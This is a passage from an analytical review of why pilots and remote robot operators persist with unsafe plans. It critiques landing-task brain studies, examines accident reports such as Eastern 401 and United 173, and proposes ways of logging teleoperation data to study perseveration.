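Part of the evidence for the DLPFC proposal comes from *Affective decision making under uncertainty during a plausible aviation task*, in which Causse, Péran and colleagues (2013) scanned 15 non-pilots while they decided whether to land an imaginary aircraft. Two markers on a simplified cockpit instrument showed how far the aircraft was from the ideal path. Landing was always safe when both markers were near the centre and never safe when they were far from it. In between, the chance of a safe landing was 50%, though participants did not know this.

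Participants had 2.5 seconds to choose between landing and a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and circling back to try again. In half of the runs, they learned only whether each decision was correct. In the other half, they also gained or lost money:

| Decision | If landing was safe | If landing was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Land | +€5 | −€2 |
| Go around | −€5 | −€2 |

The researchers deliberately penalized every go-around because, for an airline crew, a go-around always uses extra time and fuel, while landing in poor conditions rarely ends in an accident. The researchers also told participants that safety was essential.

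*The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making* (Causse, Dehais and colleagues, 2013) reports that money led people to accept more ambiguous landings in this task. Twelve people outside a scanner accepted 31% of them without money and 70% with it. For six people inside a scanner, the figure rose from 46% to 66%. An earlier experiment, *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, found that money also led 19 pilots to make riskier decisions, especially when the situation was ambiguous, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

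Both 2013 papers interpret this as a shift from "cold" reasoning to "hot" reasoning, in which emotion has more influence. The payments suggest a simpler explanation. If q is the chance that landing is safe, landing earns 5q − 2(1 − q) on average, and going around earns −5q − 2(1 − q). Landing therefore earns 10q more, which is a gain whenever there is any chance that it is safe. Someone who cared only about money would have accepted every ambiguous landing. The people who turned down 30% of them gave up money, perhaps for safety.

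The brain results are harder to interpret. Among the 15 people scanned, ambiguous approaches increased activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC). When money was also at stake, people with less activity in the right DLPFC were worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe approaches, as measured by d′. Causse and colleagues take this as a sign that money and uncertainty disrupted rational decision-making.

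But d′ measures the ability to tell safe approaches from unsafe ones, not willingness to land. Someone who accepts 84% of safe approaches and 16% of unsafe ones has a d′ of about 2. If money leads that person to accept 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2, although they now attempt about three times as many unsafe landings. The average d′ of 2.51 is also puzzling, because chance decided the outcome of ambiguous approaches, so nobody could reliably tell which were safe. For a person with no bias towards either answer, that score corresponds to about 90% correct.

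Causse and colleagues also conclude that the DLPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex responded to uncertainty only when no money was at stake. However, their tables list peaks of activity in both regions under both conditions. When they tested directly whether money changed the response to uncertainty, they found a difference only in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain.

In the scan of six people, DLPFC activity was higher without money and vmPFC activity was higher with it. That would fit a theory that money weakens control and strengthens attachment to a goal, but the vmPFC also responds to rewards in general. The evidence is weak in any case. The paper reports p < 0.001, but its scores of about 2.3 standard deviations correspond to p ≈ 0.01, without any correction for searching the whole brain.

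A more basic limitation is that participants decided on each approach afresh. Going around would not have lost them any progress towards landing, and they had all the relevant information in front of them. The task therefore measures how people respond to money when they know they are taking a risk, which has some bearing on deliberate perseveration but very little on the nine robot operators.

The pilots' heart rates were higher when money was at stake. They pressed a button to decide in both conditions, so physical effort is a less likely explanation than in the robot study, where the people who persisted were still steering. But the pilots may have been trying harder or enjoying the chance to win, so a faster pulse doesn't show that stress impaired their judgement.

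### Alarms that people do not hear

All the warnings in the low-battery mission were silent, but adding a sound might not have helped. People absorbed in a demanding visual task can fail to notice even a loud, unexpected sound, a failure psychologists call inattentional deafness. Dehais and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, whose co-pilot kept the aircraft in a steep climb despite more than 70 audible stall warnings. The number of warnings alone does not show whether the co-pilot failed to hear them or heard them and did not believe them.

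Laboratory recordings show that people can miss a sound at an early stage of processing. The brain normally produces an electrical response about a tenth of a second after a sound, and another, associated with attention, after about three-tenths of a second. Dehais and colleagues cite experiments in which both responses were smaller when people missed the sound. The first response comes so soon that reluctance to believe an alarm would not easily explain why it was smaller.

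An fMRI experiment with a flying task suggests how this happens. When participants missed a sound, some frontal regions and a visual area that processes motion were more active, while the connection to hearing areas was weaker. Dehais and colleagues suggest that the frontal regions were restricting hearing to protect the visual task. The increased frontal activity does not fit easily with a general theory of weakened frontal control. The researchers acknowledge that these studies do not establish what the DLPFC was doing.

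In some experiments, people missed sounds when only the visual task was made harder, without any threat or long-standing goal. Visual load is therefore a rival explanation for missed sounds as well as for the missed battery warnings. To separate its effect from those of stress and commitment, researchers could vary the difficulty of the steering, the operator's stress and how much of the target the operator had already read, then measure how often operators noticed an alarm.

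### Stimulation, drugs and training

Experiments that directly change the DLPFC's activity support a causal role for it in abilities that operators need. In one that Dehais and colleagues describe, disrupting the DLPFC with magnetic pulses left people unable to divide and switch attention between sight and hearing. In others, disrupting it made people take more risks, and stimulating it made them more cautious. None of these experiments tested whether an operator would abandon a goal.

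Two studies found that a weak electric current applied over the DLPFC improved people's ability to switch between rules. Each had only about 30 participants, and Dehais and colleagues warn that responses to such stimulation vary widely between people. A study that splits 30 people equally between real and sham stimulation has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large, about one standard deviation. Neither study checked whether the improvement lasted.

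Dehais and colleagues also mention a trial in which, after 30 days, the Alzheimer's drug donepezil slightly improved pilots' ability to retain complex procedures and deal with emergencies in a simulator. They doubt that giving drugs to healthy operators would be ethical or practical, and find training and meditation more reasonable.

If stress makes people fall back on automatic responses, operators have a further reason to rehearse the recall until they let go of the joystick without thinking.

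## Flight simulators, accident records and remotely operated vehicles

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, far more often than the ISAE operators rehearsed a low battery, yet accident reports show that some still carry on with a plan after it has become dangerous. Unlike most laboratory experiments, these reports cover experienced people in real danger, but they give much better evidence about what the crews did than about what the crews had noticed.

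### Counting decisions to continue

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) examined 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had found the crew at least partly responsible. A panel of four developed a way to break each accident down into specific errors. One member then applied it to all 37 accidents and identified 302 errors. Of these, 51 were "tactical decision errors", spread over 25 accidents.

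In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998) found that about three quarters of the 51 errors, or about 38, were plan continuation errors. That is roughly one in eight of all the errors the NTSB had listed.

The share is high partly because of how the NTSB defined tactical decision errors. The category included failing to change a course of action despite a signal to do so, and failing to heed a warning that suggested a change. Errors of continuation were therefore bound to be common in it.

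The NTSB also had a rule for errors that were both a wrong action and a failure to act, such as when one crew kept descending without seeing the runway. If the wrong action continued an existing plan, the reviewer recorded the failure to do something else, in this case "Did not execute a go-around at decision height." Decision height is the height at which pilots must break off an approach unless they can see the runway. Captains made 44 tactical decision errors while flying the aircraft, and 26 of these (59%) were omissions. Sixteen of the 26 were failures to break off an approach, but they came from only ten accidents, so they are not all independent.

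These numbers do not distinguish unaware from deliberate perseveration. The NTSB chose not to code errors of perception, attention or reasoning, because they rarely leave a trace in the wreckage. It would record "did not execute a go-around" both for a captain who never realised that an approach had gone wrong and for one who realised it and continued.

Orasanu and Martin (1998), in a paper also titled *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, suggest four reasons why crews continue. The cues may be too ambiguous for the crew to recognize that the plan should change, or the crew may underestimate the risk, put punctuality or other goals ahead of safety, or fail to think through the consequences. Ambiguous cues would lead to unaware perseveration, and conflicting goals to the deliberate kind. A crew that underestimates the risk or does not think through the consequences falls in between, because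 it knows about the bad weather but not how much it matters. These reasons are hypotheses, and the accident reports do not show how often each one applied.

Tessier and Dehais write that, according to the French air accident bureau, attentional tunneling was responsible for more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes. They do not identify the bureau's report, and the figure is hard to interpret without it. Light aircraft usually carry no voice recorder, and the NTSB was unwilling to code lapses of attention even for airliners that had one. The figure may be a count of deaths in flights where the pilot pressed on, with tunneling as the presumed cause. It also counts casualties rather than accidents, so a few crashes with several people on board could raise it considerably.

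### Eastern 401: a descent that nobody noticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was about to land at Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel had locked into place failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades on autopilot while they looked into the fault.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes how everyone in the cockpit became preoccupied with the fault. The captain and first officer struggled with the light's lens, which had jammed when the first officer tried to put it back. The second officer went below the flight deck to look at the nose gear, and an airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, somebody had accidentally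 disconnected the autopilot and the crew had not noticed.

Ninety-four seconds before the crash, a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. About a minute later, a controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display. Brief false readings were common, so the controller was not alarmed and only asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew answered that they would like to turn back. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said they had done something to the altitude, then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. In his last recorded response, the captain asked what was happening. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later from their injuries.

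The first officer's question is strong evidence that the crew did not know they were descending. Like the case of the nine operators who missed the low-battery warning, the accident is a fairly clear example of unaware perseveration. Unlike the goal in the robot experiment, checking the nose wheel was still worth doing, but somebody now urgently needed to fly the aircraft. Had anyone noticed the altitude in time, the crew could have climbed and gone back to the light afterward.

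The accident also shows how a person with the right information can fail to pass it on. The controller could see the altitude on the screen, but asked a question that the crew could answer without checking their instruments. A question about altitude would have been harder to answer without checking, although only about half a minute remained.

### United 173: a crew that knew how much fuel it had

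United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978 when its wheels came down with a thump and the aircraft swung to one side. The nose-wheel light came on, but the lights for the main wheels did not. The crew circled near the airport for about an hour while they checked the landing gear and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The engines then ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

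Dehais and colleagues cite this accident as an example of perseveration, and write that the pilots were so fixated on the landing gear that they "forgot to check the fuel tank instrument". The official investigation found something different. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) records that the crew discussed the fuel again and again:

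1. At about 5:49 p.m., 26 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked the captain how much fuel was showing. The captain answered "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds, and said that the fuel pump lights were starting to blink, as they should at that level.
2. The captain asked for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air. The flight engineer warned that this would leave them really low on fuel.
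3. The captain had the flight engineer tell the airline's staff in Portland that they would land with about 4,000 pounds, at about 6:05.
4. The flight engineer reported 3,000 pounds. The captain then sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin preparations were going.
5. The first officer said that they were going to lose an engine. The captain asked, "Why?" The first officer replied, "Fuel."

The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so 5,000 pounds would last less than 23 minutes, until just before 6:12. By 6:05 it would have burned about 3,500 pounds, leaving 1,500 rather than 4,000. The captain evidently knew how much fuel there was but hadn't worked out how long it would last.

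This puts the captain between unaware and deliberate perseveration. Someone who had knowingly risked running out of fuel would not have needed to ask why an engine was failing. But unlike the Eastern crew, the captain had access to the crucial number, which had come up several times. The nearest case among the robot operators is the one who understood the low-battery message and stayed at the target, believing that the battery would last. That operator had made a judgement about time, whereas the recording from Flight 173 does not show that the captain ever did.

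The NTSB also could not tell how much the other two crew members understood, even with a recording of the conversation. It concluded that they had either failed to grasp how critical the fuel state was or had known of the danger but failed to get their concern across to the captain.

A fuel gauge that showed the time remaining might have helped this captain more than a louder alarm. Orasanu and Martin suggest displays that show how long a deteriorating situation will take to become critical, and give fuel and reserve batteries as examples. A reading of "twenty-two minutes left" would have clearly conflicted with a plan to spend another 15 minutes in the air and then fly an approach. A robot's battery display could likewise show how many seconds the operator can stay before the robot has too little charge to return.

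The official report also gives a reason not to rely on a second person to break the fixation. The investigators believed that the other crew members' remarks about fuel had not conveyed the danger. In its later review, the NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error in 31 of the 37 accidents. The errors that most often went unchallenged were the captain's failures to act on a tactical decision. Like the flight engineer's reports, a recall message that gives only the battery level may not convey the danger.

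### Judging a decision by how it ended

Investigators already know that a crash happened, so they can easily pick out the cues that pointed towards it. The crew met the same cues among many others, most of which turned out not to matter. Orasanu and Martin point out that a good decision can turn out badly, and vice versa. For instance, two aircraft may fly the same approach in gusty weather, and only one may meet a dangerous change of wind. Calling only that crew's decision an error would be hindsight bias.

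A decision to continue can look ordinary at the time, as it did on Flight 1420 from Dallas/Fort Worth to Little Rock. According to a presentation by NASA (2009), the flight left more than two hours late, and the airline's dispatcher suggested hurrying the approach because there were thunderstorms on both sides of a clear airport. The crew saw on radar that the storms were about 15 miles away and concluded that they had time to land. Airline crews typically weave around storms and usually land. As the reported winds got worse, the crew discussed whether landing was still legal, but not whether to continue the approach.

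The crew therefore had the relevant facts and apparently never asked whether to divert to another airport. This is some of the best field evidence for persistence without reconsideration. However, a voice recorder can show only that nobody mentioned diverting, not that nobody thought of it.

Investigators also differ in how closely they examine decisions to continue. Strauch (2016), in *Decision Errors and Accidents*, contrasts a marine investigation that assessed the captain's thinking without any recorded data with an aviation investigation that examined violations of procedure but not the decision to continue. A count of such decisions across both kinds of report would therefore depend partly on what the investigators chose to examine.

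An article from the Flight Safety Foundation reports that plan continuation bias was among the most common themes in a study of 19 airline accidents. The study's researchers think that other crews, knowing only what the accident crews knew at each moment, would be vulnerable to similar errors. If they are right, comparing the personalities of crews that crashed with those of crews that did not would reveal little, because the difference might lie in circumstances such as the wind.

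### Flights that pressed on safely

Orasanu and Martin acknowledge in a note that they cannot know how often pilots continued with their plans in very similar circumstances and came to no harm. Without that number, the share of accidents in which pilots continued is weak evidence of how dangerous continuing is.

Suppose 10,000 flights meet doubtful weather on approach, 9,900 continue and 100 divert, and the accident rate is one in 1,000 for both groups. On average, there would be about ten accidents among the flights that continued and 0.1 among those that diverted. Continuing would account for 99% of the accidents even though it was no more dangerous than diverting. Continuing in bad weather is probably riskier, but how much riskier cannot be worked out from a count of accidents alone.

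Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, bring together figures from several sources:

| Source of cases | Share involving plan continuation errors |
|---|---|
| Tactical decision errors in the NTSB's airline accidents | About 75% |
| Bad-weather accidents among private, charter and commuter flights | 62% |
| Incident reports by pilots of such flights about weather decisions | 35% |

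The incident reports include flights that ended safely, but only those whose pilots thought the event worth reporting. In about two-thirds of the reports that described a plan continuation error, the pilots said that they should have done something differently. Incident reports probably miss many cases of unaware perseveration, because a pilot who pressed on without noticing anything wrong and landed safely would have had nothing to report.

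Radar avoids this problem because it tracks every flight, not only the ones that go wrong. Orasanu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Rhoda and Pawlak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that pilots were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm rather than around it the nearer they were to the airport.

This resembles the ship-fire experiment, in which people were more reluctant to leave a fire they had nearly put out. But distance from the airport affects more than how close a flight is to completion. Pilots on final approach have less room to go round a storm, and a flight two minutes from landing will spend less time in bad weather than one with 20 minutes to go. However, an aircraft near the ground has little height in which to recover if the wind suddenly changes. To show that pilots were too reluctant to turn away, researchers would have to compare flights with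 the same storm ahead, the same room to manoeuvre and the same risk.

Pilots experience the safe flights that accident reports leave out, and this may mislead them. Orasanu and Martin suggest that crews who have succeeded with a risky course of action expect it to work again. If each landing in certain weather had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an accident, about 82% of pilots who made 200 such landings would never have one. Their confidence would be understandable, but 200 safe landings are weak evidence about such a rare event.

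Pilots are also more familiar with the pressures that compete with safety than with danger itself. Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a large US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk at work, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But when the pilots rated how often different risks affected their decisions, threats to punctuality, costs and their careers all ranked above physical danger. A pilot may therefore have spent years giving up small safety margins to save time, and almost never have seen it go badly.

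The NTSB did find comparison figures for one such pressure, running late. Of the 31 accident flights with usable records, 17 (55%) were late. In a sample of ordinary flights, 17% to 28% left late and 21% to 35% arrived late, depending on the year. This would fit the idea that crews under pressure to arrive are less willing to give up an approach. Bad weather could also cause both delays and accidents, but the NTSB cited weather as a factor in only seven of the 17 late flights.

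The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an accident flight counted as late if it had left late or was likely to arrive late, whereas each figure for ordinary flights covers only one of these. The accident group also had only 31 flights, so its exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 73%. Lateness was associated with accidents of every kind, including failed takeoffs, not specifically with decisions to continue.

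The evidence for fatigue is slightly more specific. Half of the captains had been awake for more than 12 hours, and half of the first officers for more than 11. Crew members who had been awake longer than this made more tactical decision errors. This is consistent with fatigue contributing to perseveration, but people who have been awake longer are also more likely to be flying at night, and the NTSB could not separate the effects of fatigue from those of darkness.

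### Simulated flights

A simulator records every pilot's decision, whether or not the flight ends well. In the GHOST experiment on landing in fog, three of the seven pilots who flew without the countermeasure landed safely. In real life, their flights would probably have left no record of a bad decision.

Simulators can also recreate part of what happened to Eastern 401. In the first trap in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, the autopilot was supposed to hold the aircraft level but began to climb when the aircraft neared its maximum speed. The only sign was that the vertical speed on the main flight display turned red and no longer matched the one the pilot had selected. Eight of the ten pilots never noticed the change. They had nothing like a jammed lens to distract them, so a crew can miss an unexpected change of altitude even without a fault to work on.

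In the second trap, the autopilot disconnected because the aircraft was flying too fast. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, so the pilots had to discover from the displays that nobody was flying the aircraft. All ten noticed that something had happened, but three did not handle it correctly. People may therefore notice an alarm and still misidentify the problem.

Orasanu and colleagues wrote in 2002 that most research on pilots' perception of risk had used private pilots, who flew a simulated cross-country trip and decided whether to continue or divert. That decision is closer to a robot operator's than the one in the brain-scan landing task, because pilots who turn back lose progress they have already made.

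In a 2011 simulator study, Causse, Dehais, Arexis and Pastor found a link between pilots' card-sorting errors and continued landings. This suggests that a test taken on the ground could identify pilots who are likely to persist with a landing. In their later review, Dehais and colleagues do not report the number of pilots or the strength of the correlation, which are both needed to judge whether such a test would work.

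With 30 pilots, a correlation between test scores and the decision to continue a landing has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the correlation were 0.4 and half of all pilots continued, an airline that used the test to divide pilots into two equal groups, likely to continue and likely to turn back, would put about three in ten in the wrong group. The test might still be useful in research, but that error rate is too high to justify grounding pilots.

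The correlation was also with total card-sorting errors, only some of which are perseverative. People also make errors because they lose track of the right rule or take a long time to find it. If total errors predict continued landings, a general difference in memory or attention could be the reason. Age could also explain it, since Dehais and colleagues describe the brain circuits involved as impaired in elderly people. A stronger test would count perseverative errors separately, compare pilots of the same age, and check whether each pilot had understood how bad the weather was.

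### Records that could show why remote operators persist

Airliner accidents are indirect evidence about remote operators of robots and vehicles, because an airline crew shares the danger and can feel the aircraft move. The captain of Flight 173 heard and felt the landing gear drop, whereas a remote operator might have seen only that an indicator light had not come on. An operator who is not on board may also be more willing to risk the vehicle.

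Remote operation helps researchers because every command and picture passes through a computer, which can log exactly what the operator saw and did. To distinguish the kinds of perseveration, a log from a drone, remotely driven car or other robot would need to include the following.

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every recall or cancelled goal, including those that ended safely | How often operators persist |
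| The contents of the screen at each moment | Whether the operator could have seen the warning |
| Joystick commands and changes of mode | When the operator took back control, and for how long |
| Gaze, or a spoken or typed response to the warning | Whether the operator noticed and understood it |
| The operator's own estimate of the time left | Whether the operator misjudged the risk |
| The charge or fuel needed to get home | Whether it was reasonable to stay |

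The operator's estimate is useful only if researchers collect it before the outcome is known, because someone who has just lost a vehicle may sincerely remember having had no warning, or having had doubts all along. Asking during a mission could break the operator's fixation, so researchers might ask in only a random sample of recalls and compare those with the rest.

An invented example shows why the safe outcomes matter. Suppose a company logs 1,000 recalls. In 80 of them the operator misses the warning, and 72 of these operators persist. The other 920 operators notice the warning, and 46 persist anyway. That makes 118 cases of perseveration, 61% of them unaware. If half of the 72 unaware operators lost the vehicle but only a tenth of the 46 deliberate ones did, because they watched the battery, the company would lose about 41 vehicles, 36 of them to unaware operators. In its accident reports,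 nearly 90% of perseveration would appear to be unaware.

With the full log, the company could also work out how much a better warning would help. If every operator noticed the recall and 5% of them persisted, as in the example, there would be 50 cases instead of 118. The company could not calculate this from the accident reports alone, because they leave out the 874 operators who noticed the warning and let the vehicle go.

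Logs alone would not remove hindsight bias. Orasanu and Martin suggest searching reports of flights that did not crash for the cues found in accidents. With remote vehicles, researchers could go further by mixing safe and unsafe missions and showing reviewers each recording only up to the moment of decision. Before learning what happened next, the reviewers would judge whether the operator should have stopped.

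Companies should also look for operators who take over too soon. In Bogg and Birrell's simulated fleets, people often intervened when a vehicle had stopped for a good reason. A company that recorded only the times operators held on for too long might make its vehicles harder to take over and so prevent some necessary interventions.
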